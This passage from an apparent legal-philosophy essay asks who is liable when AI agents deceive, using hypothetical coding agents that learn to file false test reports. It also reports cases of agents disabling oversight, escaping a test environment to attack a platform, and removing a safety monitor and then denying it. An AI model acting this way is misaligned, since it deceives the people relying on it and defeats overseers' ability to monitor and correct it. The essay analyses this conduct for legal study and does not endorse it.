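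A court might even consider calling this intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a note to the Second Restatement that treats people as having wanted a result if they go ahead knowing that it is "certain, or substantially certain." The second developer can be practically sure that some customer will believe a false report. But lawyers generally reserve this rule for harm to a particular person or a small group. Otherwise every carmaker would be treated as intending the road deaths it can predict from statistics.

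The third company runs the same audits but looks only at the overall accuracy of the agent's reports. Suppose the agent fails 5 percent of its training tasks. Once the habit has spread, 100,000 audits will cover about 5,000 failed tasks and expose about 4,950 false reports. The other 95,050 reports are true, so the company sees 95 percent accuracy and is satisfied. Checking the failed tasks separately would have taken an afternoon and shown that 99 percent of the reports on them were false. This developer is negligent because it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.

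The fourth company audits 60 percent of reports, well above the 50 percent at which false reports should stop benefiting the agent, and studies the results closely. But the software that reruns the tests has a flaw that nobody in the field has noticed. Instead of running them again, it sometimes returns results that the agent saved earlier, so false reports pass both the evaluator and the audit. Training still rewards these reports for misleading, so they meet the training-history definition, but the developer could not have known.

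| The developer | Intent? | Recklessness? | Negligence? | Strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the false reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw them and went on | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never separated out the failed tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relied on audit software with an unknown flaw | No | No | No | Depends on the law |

The last entry is uncertain because some strict liability rules are less strict than others. The fourth developer could lose under California's hindsight test but might avoid liability under the Third Restatement or the European Union's development-risk defence.

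A tribunal using the training-history definition would find all four agents deceptive. The first three developers could have identical training logs, and the tribunal would need emails, meeting minutes and testimony to distinguish those developers.

### What a developer could foresee

The fourth developer is not found negligent because it could not have foreseen the problem. In American negligence law, foreseeability helps decide whether the developer owed the injured person any care (duty), whether it took too little care (breach), and whether the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness (proximate cause). A plainly careless developer might still win on proximate cause if a false test report led to an injury through a very unlikely chain of events.

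Many scholars doubt that this framework can cope with AI. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from LawAI, describes the worry that a developer will call a harmful outcome unforeseeable because the chain of causes was novel, complex or obscure. The experiments lend this worry some support, since it would have been hard to predict from the scoring rules alone that a model rewarded for faking test results would also sabotage code meant to detect cheating. If claimants had to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen that exact behaviour, most would lose.

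The article argues that such reasoning puts the loss on the wrong party. It attributes opacity and unpredictability to developers' choices rather than to anything inherent in advanced AI, because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability and predictability. Where those choices make unexpected outcomes more likely, it argues, courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in the injured person's favour. The most urgent change would come at the duty stage, where judges would replace detailed inquiries into the facts with clear categories that favour claimants. They would still look closely at the facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, to keep liability from spreading too far. The proposal covers only personal injury, which leaves out most false test reports.

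The premise that developers choose opacity is convincing for evaluation practices, since the third developer could easily have looked at the failed tasks separately. It is less convincing for the network itself. Nobody seems to know how to build an equally capable coding agent whose inner workings engineers can read, so the developer's main alternative to an opaque agent was to build no agent. Even so, an agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse for taking fewer precautions, because it is a reason to take more.

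The answer also depends heavily on how specifically a court describes what the developer had to foresee. Starace and colleagues cite tests by Meinke and colleagues in which models from five families deceived strategically, for example by disabling oversight mechanisms or slipping subtle errors into their work. According to Starace and colleagues, nobody had designed these models to deceive and no reward had encouraged it, though the claim about rewards is hard to check because the companies don't publish them. Yet Starace and colleagues also conclude that deception is a baseline property of the technology, which every sufficiently capable model will develop. If they are right about all of this, a developer can't foresee which kind of deception will appear but should expect some.

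But such a broad forecast doesn't establish negligence, because the claimant must also identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. The general expectation that capable models deceive wouldn't have given the third developer a reason to examine failed tasks separately, but a more specific warning would have. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training against two easy tests produces programs that pass those tests and fail harder ones, so a developer who used the same kind of reward after that could hardly call the result a surprise.

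Courts expect manufacturers to keep up with such findings. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to follow new scientific discoveries. By that standard, the fourth developer's excuse lasts only until someone publishes the flaw in the audit software. A developer that keeps using the software unrepaired after that is in the same position as the third developer, or the second if its engineers have read the paper.

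A company that publishes its own evaluators' failures creates evidence against itself, which might discourage publication. But publishing also puts every competitor on notice, and a claimant's lawyers may be able to obtain unpublished findings anyway.

California's attorney general relies on this kind of notice in the public nuisance suit against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks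 for nearly a decade and knew that its models often take deceptive actions to complete their tasks.

These are allegations, and they are about hacking more than deception. The most damaging is probably that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The company resembles the second developer if employees saw the signs and ignored them, and the third if they missed signs they should have seen.

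### Judging people by what the agent does

Under a proposal by Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, courts would often not need to examine the developer's state of mind. Many legal rules apply only to people who act with a certain intention, and AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so companies might escape those rules by using AI. Ayres and Balkin want the law to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, they want courts to ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Where a human would already be held to a higher standard, such as a trustee's duties of loyalty and care, they want the same standard to apply when an AI program does the work.

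Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright, but it would also change a fraud claim over a test report. If a human programmer tells a client that all tests passed, the client normally has to prove that the programmer knew this was false or didn't care whether it was true. When the coding agent writes the same sentence, nobody at the third company knows about it, so the claim fails. Under their approach, the client would have to prove only that the company trained or tested the agent unreasonably. The misleading dashboard should be enough to prove that, but the fourth developer would still not be liable.

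Ayres and Balkin's proposal divides the burden between developers and users. When discussing defamation, they say that current language models are too unreliable to trust without checking, so users must take reasonable steps to verify what they publish. By the same reasoning, a medical company that installed the agent's software in an insulin pump without rerunning the tests would share the blame.

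Ayres and Balkin partly agree with the developer who says that a finding of deception is not about the system. They write that AI programs are not "the responsible actors" and that the law should concentrate on the people behind them. But they use this point to explain why the developer should pay, while the developer hopes it will soften a ruling against its agent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further by treating the AI system's conduct itself as intentional. They propose factors for deciding when a court should do this for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

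One weakness in Ayres and Balkin's defence of the change is that the liability falls on engineers and companies, who can be scared out of doing lawful things. Ayres and Balkin explain that the law asks what people actually intended mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone of making online threats without showing that the person understood how the words might frighten others. A looser rule might scare people out of saying lawful things. Ayres and Balkin reply that AI programs have no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence. That's true, but a small company might withdraw a useful agent rather than defend its audit practices in court.

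This drawback seems acceptable for ordinary damages, since makers of cars and ladders already face it. It is harder to accept if a ruling carries the stigma of fraud or leads to criminal punishment. The third developer, for example, was careless with its numbers but did not lie.

### Which developer?

So far, "the developer" has been a single company, apart from a contractor who skipped some checks. A commercial model may involve more parties. Suppose a base developer trains a model to predict text. A second firm sells training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with programs that run the tests. Paid raters and another company's AI evaluator score the agent's reports. A fifth party uses these tasks and scores to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for that party's own purposes.

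Taken literally, the phrase "rewarded misleading evaluators" applies only to the fine-tuner, whose algorithm turned the scores into new weights. But the others affect how common false reports become. If the model in the test-report example had begun by reporting falsely on 0.02 percent of failed tasks instead of 2 percent, 20 rounds of training would have brought the rate to about 40 percent instead of nearly 99. By supplying that more honest model, the base developer would have cut the number of false reports by more than half, even though it rewarded nothing.

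Sometimes one party is clearly at fault. If the environment supplier knows that its program counts a crashed test as a pass, the supplier is at fault, though the fine-tuner may be too if it never tried a few tasks itself. If raters are given two minutes per report and told to approve anything plausible, they have done their job, and whoever set those terms should answer for the result.

It is harder when every link works as promised. Suppose the raters catch 30 percent of false reports, the AI evaluator also catches 30 percent, and both suppliers admit this openly. A false report scores minus 1 if either catches it and 1 otherwise, so the two together need to catch at least half. If their mistakes are unrelated, they catch

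1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

or 51 percent, and false reports don't pay. But if both fall for the same fluent summaries, they catch only 30 percent between them. A false report then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, against 0 for an honest one, and the habit spreads.

Neither supplier broke a promise, and nothing was wrong with the base model or the tasks. The problem came from the combination, and only the fine-tuner could see it, because nobody else had both sets of scores. It could have tested the two checks by planting 1,000 reports it knew were false. If the checks were independent, they would have caught about 510 between them. If one added nothing to the other, they would have caught about 300. A fine-tuner that skipped such an easy test looks negligent. The answer might change if the evaluator's maker had trained the evaluator to imitate those same raters, and so to repeat their mistakes,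 without telling the fine-tuner.

The literature on AI liability contains little on raters or environment suppliers, but its general principles support the same conclusion. Ayres and Balkin liken the companies that pretrain a model, fine-tune it and offer it to the public to companies that contribute to a finished product, each with duties that depend on its role. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from LawAI, advises lawmakers to work out which actor is best placed to prevent the harm. Here that is the fine-tuner, although the base developer may be much richer.

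The EU's AI Act already sets out when a company that modifies an AI system takes on its maker's duties. It calls the maker a "provider" and the business that uses the system a "deployer", and providers have far heavier obligations. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, explain that under Article 25 a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment.

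It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model counts as a provider. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the fine-tuner's obligations to the modification, which seems to imply that any fine-tuning makes the company a provider. Hacker and colleagues prefer a second reading, based on an analogy with Article 25. Under this reading, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's risks, but all fine-tuners would still have to test whether they had made the risks worse. A fine-tuner that raised the rate of false reports from 2 to 99 percent would then probably become a provider, and the planted reports would be a sensible way to test for such a change.

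In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb that treats anyone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easier to apply, but it fits learned deception badly because a short training run using a tiny fraction of that computing power can teach a model to make false reports. Hacker and colleagues had already made a similar objection to a Californian proposal that counted anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer, since a company can change a model's risks without spending much.

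The AI Act's categories assign duties in advance but don't determine who is at fault when something goes wrong. A provider may have done everything the Act required and still have an agent that deceives, like the fourth developer's. A rater who secretly approved reports without reading them would be at fault despite being neither provider nor deployer.

### Suing over conduct instead of a product

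Claimants can also base a case on what developers knew and did, without claiming that any product was defective. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and know of no reliable way to control them. It quotes the companies' executives at length, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

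The plaintiffs are suing under a California statute against unfair competition, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies broke it by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. They want the court to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). They are not seeking compensation for an injured customer. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the filing, no company had filed a response and no court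 had ruled.

Florida's suit against OpenAI combines both approaches, with two counts each of negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also accuses Sam Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct". The state would have to prove that accusation from what Altman knew and did.

The nonprofits' allegations about knowledge are broad. A company may know that its systems sometimes behave in ways it didn't intend without knowing of any particular danger, just as a developer may know that its evaluator is fallible without knowing that training has begun to reward false reports. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of control problems, but objects that they tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft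 will do either, but airlines still manage the risk.

A case about a developer's conduct can still require findings about its systems. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. One is deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. To prove that a company did this, the plaintiffs would have to show that its systems can escape. They could prove another of the practices, trying to build superintelligence, without showing that the company succeeded.

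## Can the system itself still be said to have done wrong?

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco describe AI systems as escaping, and California's attorney general describes OpenAI's agents as attacking another company's platform. There is a serious case for taking this wording literally, though Ayres and Balkin would presumably treat it as shorthand for what people did, since they think AI programs are not the responsible actors.

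Some of the disagreement comes from the word "wrong". Someone who says that the coding agent did wrong by falsely reporting success might mean only that it did a prohibited thing, which is all a system finding requires. They might also mean that it broke a duty of its own, or even that it is blameworthy. A dog that bites a child has done something that must not happen again, and in many places a court can declare it dangerous, but dogs have no duties and few people would say it deserves blame. A company that files its accounts late has broken a duty, and even people who doubt that a company can deserve blame would agree.

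### The apprentice mechanic

Imagine an apprentice who joins a garage at sixteen. The owner pays him a bonus for every car he certifies as roadworthy and never checks the cars himself. Within a year the apprentice certifies almost everything, including a car with worn-out brakes, and the customer crashes. A court would certainly want to hear about the bonus, but the apprentice still inspected the brakes and signed the form.

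Everyone's dispositions come from genes, parents, teachers and luck that they did not choose. If that were enough to make an act someone else's, no one could be said to do anything. A developer who says training explains the agent's false reports therefore needs to point to a difference between the agent and the apprentice. There are many such differences. The apprentice knows what happens to people in cars without brakes, could have resigned, and had lived for sixteen years before he met the owner. These differences matter a great deal to whether he deserves blame, but much less to whether he signed the certificate. The agent likewise read the test results and wrote the report.

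Floridi and Sanders make a similar distinction in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They hold that an artificial agent can be morally accountable, meaning that it can be the source of a good or bad action, without being morally responsible, which would require intentions and other mental states. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of something good when it finds a missing person, whatever it understands about the rescue. When an artificial agent is the source of something bad, they suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They also think that people who always look for a guilty human may overlook harm that no individual human caused.

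Their word "accountable" is unfortunate, because in ordinary English it suggests someone who has to explain or pay. An agent that gives false reports can't be relied on to explain its actions, and it has no money to pay with. Their account also makes agency relative to a "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features that an observer takes into account. A customer sees an agent that adapts to new tasks by itself, while an engineer with the training code may see a mechanism following fixed rules. The customer's view, or a regulator's, seems at least as relevant as the engineer's, even though the developer could say the engineer's is the accurate one, because a red line is supposed to protect people who have to rely on the system's outputs.

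In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin goes further than Floridi and Sanders, arguing that people's actual practices of praise and blame require less than philosophers usually assume, so robots that can follow moral rules could belong to the moral community. A tribunal wouldn't need to accept this to make a finding about the system.

### Duties without rights

A more modest way for the law to treat an AI agent as a wrongdoer is to give it duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law recognise AI agents as "legal actors", which can take actions that the law attributes to them and have duties that those actions may violate. A legal actor needn't be a legal person, because legal persons also have rights, and an entity can have one without the other. For example, the law protects the interests of young children and comatose patients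 while expecting little or nothing of them. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could equally impose duties on an AI agent without protecting its interests.

They acknowledge that slavery is the main historical example of duties without rights, and they reject it as a model for anything. In their view, an AI agent qualifies for duties because it can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. They agree that after a stabbing we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

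Many legal duties involve a mental state, such as intending to mislead a client. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that much of what the law means by intention may be functional, meaning a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it. This is close to Thormann's generalised desires. O'Keefe and colleagues add that courts could set aside the question of whether AI agents really have mental states and attribute them in whichever way best protects people.

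Their most direct argument is that if the coding agent has no duties, a company could escape the duties a human programmer owes to clients by replacing the programmer with the agent. Ayres and Balkin also worry about this gap. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that when a founder staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised, the agents' conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

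Ayres and Balkin would close the gap by judging the people behind the agent instead of the agent itself. So the gap shows that someone must have a duty, but not that the agent must. O'Keefe and colleagues have a better argument for cases where claims against people are weak. Immunity rules often protect governments and their officials from lawsuits, so an official whose AI agent breaks the law may never be held accountable. An agent built to refuse illegal orders would help even then.

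*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that it may be impossible to build such agents to specification. Advanced AI systems are not code in the conventional sense, and nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules that rule out unlawful conduct. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can guarantee obedience. It is also a reason to keep the two kinds of finding separate, since even a careful developer could end up with an agent that breaks the law.

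### Beth, Plum and the engineered agent

The best philosophical reply to all this is Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They note that people usually deny robots responsibility by naming a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or the ability to reflect on their own values, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the roboticists succeed in building every such capacity. They argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because it matters how they got their capacities and values.

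This idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, approves of her new values. She and Ann are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Yet Beth's values, unlike Ann's, seem to be the dean's rather than her own. According to Mele, a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to have their values.

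Hakli and Mäkelä say that if engineers supply an agent's values, the agent resembles Beth rather than Ann. In a summary of their later work, Hakli concludes that AI research can be responsible but AI agents can't.

The comparison with Beth is imperfect, however, because a newly trained model had no earlier values for anyone to remove. Part of what makes Beth's story disturbing is that the brainwashers bypassed her judgement to remove her considered values. Mele's later book *Free Will and Luck* (2006) has an example in which nobody loses earlier values. A goddess called Diana assembles a human zygote in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. She knows that the zygote will grow into a man called Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later, and she makes it because she wants that act to happen. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible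 for the act, but it's hard to say how he differs from anyone else in such a universe, except that somebody planned him.

Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that there is no difference that matters. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Plum kills White for personal advantage, and does so in four different stories:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by a kind of radio.
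2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously in childhood that he reasons selfishly.
4. Plum had an ordinary childhood, but the past and the laws of nature fully determine what he does.

In every story Plum wants to kill White, approves of wanting it and can respond to reasons. Most people excuse Plum in the first story. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any story and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. By the same reasoning, no one is responsible if the world is deterministic.

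The coding agent could fit several of these stories. An operator who writes "always report success" into every task is somewhat like the neuroscientists with the radio. Reward training is more like the second story or the third, depending on whether it is seen as programming or as schooling. This is a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, who want engineering to excuse robots but don't want ordinary upbringing to excuse people. They need to draw a line somewhere between the second story and the fourth, and reward training falls close to any natural place to draw it.

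One might distinguish these cases from most AI deception by intention, since the dean, Diana and the neuroscientists all want the result they get, whereas most developers don't want false reports. An agent would then have a better excuse if its developer intended the deception than if its developer was merely careless. Pereboom rejects this distinction because he thinks Plum is equally blameless if his selfish reasoning comes from a machine that nobody designed.

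Pereboom's argument is too strong for a developer to use in its own defence, because it would excuse the engineers along with the agent. The engineers didn't choose their genes or upbringing either. Nor would the argument prevent the agent from being taken out of service, since Pereboom thinks we may restrain dangerous people even though they don't deserve to suffer, much as we quarantine carriers of a disease who did nothing to catch it.

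Other philosophers reply that an agent's present structure matters more than its origin. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1975 that people who identify with the desires that move them are responsible for what they do, however they came to have those desires. Beth is then as responsible for her new working habits as Ann is for hers. That is hard to accept on Beth's first morning with the habits, though it seems easier after twenty years in which she could have reconsidered them. Michael McKenna makes a related reply to Pereboom by going through the stories backwards. If it isn't clear that Plum is excused in the fourth story, and nothing relevant changes between the stories, it isn't clear that he is excused in the first.

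Present structure has the advantage that an investigator can test it, for example by checking whether the coding agent stops making false reports when it learns that the software is for an insulin pump. If it does, it may be responding to a reason for honesty, or only to what it expects a grader to reward, as o3 seemed to in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a tyrannical soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy, reconsiders his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that one could even imagine a robot in his place. An agent that could revise its values for good reasons would have a much stronger claim to own them, no matter who supplied the original ones.

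A tribunal could use training history to define deception and still side with Frankfurt in disregarding that history when assigning responsibility, because these are separate questions. Similarly, a person can break a promise only if they made one earlier, but whether they deserve blame may depend entirely on their state of mind when they broke it.

Hew's argument is simpler than Mele's or Pereboom's. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, he starts from a mousetrap, which follows rules that people gave it and deserves neither praise nor blame. He proposes tracing any system's rules to whoever supplied them, then tracing that supplier's rules in the same way. If every such chain ends with a human outside the system, the system has no moral responsibility and those humans have all of it. Learning doesn't change this, because people wrote the learning program,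 and a neural network trained by humans got its rules from humans.

Hew avoids excusing ordinary adults by saying that they help supply their own rules. This is plausible, but it assumes the point in dispute, because an agent that generates its own attempts during training may also supply some of its rules. He also quotes Aristotle, who held that an act is compelled when its source is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. The coding agent does contribute something, since it reads the failed test results and writes a report that hides them. In the same discussion, Aristotle calls it absurd to blame pleasant things for our bad acts rather than ourselves for being easily caught by them.

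These arguments leave the question of blame open, and Hakli, Mäkelä and Hew may be right that today's agents deserve none. But the arguments all concern whether an agent is responsible for what it did, which presupposes that it did something. Beth writes the papers, and Plum kills White in all four of Pereboom's stories. Even if a developer proved that its agent was blameless, the agent would still have made false reports.

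### Shielding the makers

A more practical worry is that talk of wrongdoing by machines will let people escape responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that if the law made robots legal persons, their makers and owners could use them as liability shields. An injured person would have a claim against a robot with no assets and no fear of punishment, while the people who profited from it avoided liability.

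Something similar has happened with other kinds of legal persons. The International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Council, not its members, owed the debts.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

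O'Keefe and colleagues deny that their proposal would deflect responsibility from developers and users. They say it correctly describes these people as creating and directing a new type of actor, and they would require them to make sure that their agents follow the law. Since a legal actor of this kind owns nothing and cannot take over anyone's debts, the Tin Council's trick wouldn't work. This answers the legal part of the worry raised by Bryson and colleagues, who were writing mainly about personhood, but not the rhetorical part. A company whose agent has its own duties will be tempted to announce that the agent broke them and hope that the public asks no further questions.

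### How existing rules divide the matter

California's legislators have dealt with both halves of the problem in separate statutes. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The bill contains a provision on models that use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". That provision makes the model the grammatical subject but requires the developer to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

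The duty to report a model's deception does not depend on fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarizes the duty without any exception for a developer that trained its model carefully, or any requirement to find out why the model deceived before reporting it. The bill separately bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer's state of mind therefore matters to whether its own statements violate the ban, but not to whether it must report that its model deceived it.

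The same bill applies standards from human law to models, much as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

The clause shows that legislators can write a rule about what a model did, and attach consequences to it, without first deciding whether the model or the developer was to blame. Its grammar is weak evidence that the model itself did wrong. A rule that requires airlines to report engine failures is also about what engines do, and nobody infers from it that engines are wrongdoers.

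Under California's Assembly Bill 316, people sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, compared this in its *Request for Signature* (2025) to a dog-bite case, where a negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. It added that AI has no liability insurance or bank account, so a successful defence of this kind would leave injured people with nothing.

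The enacted bill lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The person suing must still prove every element of the claim. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would go further and stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, no one had yet won with the defence that the bill prohibits.

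For the coding agent, the bill would roughly mean that after an injury, the developer could not say that the agent had decided by itself to lie about the tests. It could still say that nobody could have known about the flaw in the audit software, or that a medical company should have rerun the tests before using the code in an insulin pump. The bill stops the developer from using the agent's false report as an excuse, but it does not prevent a court from finding that the agent made one.

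Diplomats reached a similar position on weapons. In November 2019 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons systems, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In another, the states warned against anthropomorphising the technology. This is compatible with Floridi and Sanders's view that machines can be accountable, because they meant that a machine can be the source of an action, while the diplomats were referring to who must answer for a decision.

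The principles are not binding and concern weapons, not chatbots. They also do not support the claim that every finding is about people. A further principle restates the duty of states studying or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. That is a judgement about the weapon that states must make before anyone has used it wrongly.

### An agent that denied what it had done

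A case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 tests both views. An agent was moving a program between codebases for a programmer at the company. It removed the program's connection to a safety monitor to make the code match the example it was copying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor". Days earlier, another agent had switched off security alerts. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

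OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

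The developer's argument is weak here. If a finding of deception can only be about the training process, nobody can make one yet, because nobody knows which reward, if any, taught the agent to deny what it had done. A programmer who relied on the denial would hardly be satisfied to be referred to OpenAI's reward designers, who had no explanation. But anyone with the logs could establish at once that the agent removed the monitor and said that it hadn't.

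The opposing view also has trouble, because those facts don't amount to deception on most definitions. The agent may have lost track of its changes, or failed to recognise that the code it deleted was the monitor. Its earlier deliberation about the safeguards makes either mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. A single false denial also doesn't show that an agent misleads people "consistently", as the Beijing red line requires. Under the training-history definition, we can't tell whether the denial was deceptive until we know whether training rewarded such denials because they fooled evaluators.

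Senate Bill 53 would raise different questions. The programmer was working on an internal job, so the denial was plausibly directed at the developer, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that this was a test designed to provoke deception. But the agent seems to have removed the monitor first and lied about it afterwards. The lie was probably still a technique for subverting the monitor, because a monitor stays off for as long as people believe it is on, though one could argue that the lie only concealed the subversion. It is much harder to say whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

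An investigator could also criticise OpenAI's supervision of its agents without solving the mystery. The agents were able to turn off the systems that were supposed to watch them, and this had happened more than once. That criticism doesn't depend on how the company trained them. If somebody had been harmed and sued in California, OpenAI could not have argued that the agent acted autonomously. It could have argued that the harm was unforeseeable, though the earlier cases would have made that difficult.

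### Two linked findings

A tribunal that had to rule on such a case could make one finding about the system and another about the process, and require each to refer to the other. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues already has this shape, since it gives the agent a duty to obey the law and its developer a separate duty to ensure that it does. The findings can come apart in either direction:

| Case | Finding about the system | Finding about the process |
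|---|---|---|
| The developer whose manager learned of the false reports and let training continue | Deceptive | Reckless |
| The developer whose audit software had an unknown flaw | Deceptive | No fault |
| A developer that never audits, but whose agent happens never to try a false report | None | Careless evaluation |
| The agent that denied removing its monitor | It made a false denial; whether it deceived is open | Weak supervision; the role of training is unknown |

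The finding about the system would usually come first, because it needs only the agent's outputs and logs. That finding would then require the developer to open its training records, which could change the finding. If the records showed that the coding agent's false reports had spread only because they were short, a tribunal using the training-history definition would have to withdraw the word "deceptive". It could still stop customers from relying on the reports while the inquiry into the developer continued.

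## Who answers when the rule broken is an international red line?

No binding international red line on AI deception appears to be in force. To make linked findings about a system and its developer, a tribunal would have to rely on national or regional law, such as the EU's ban on deceptive techniques. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 could propose a global rule, but only governments can make it law.

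The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel and Turing prize winners, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website. In early December 2026, governments showed no sign of meeting the deadline.

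The United Nations has moved more slowly than the signatories hoped. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was meant for discussing rules, not writing a treaty, as GDN Online reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries there to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). On 23 November, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding it (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A framework for managing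 risks need not prohibit anything. His deadline for it falls almost a year after the campaigners' deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December.

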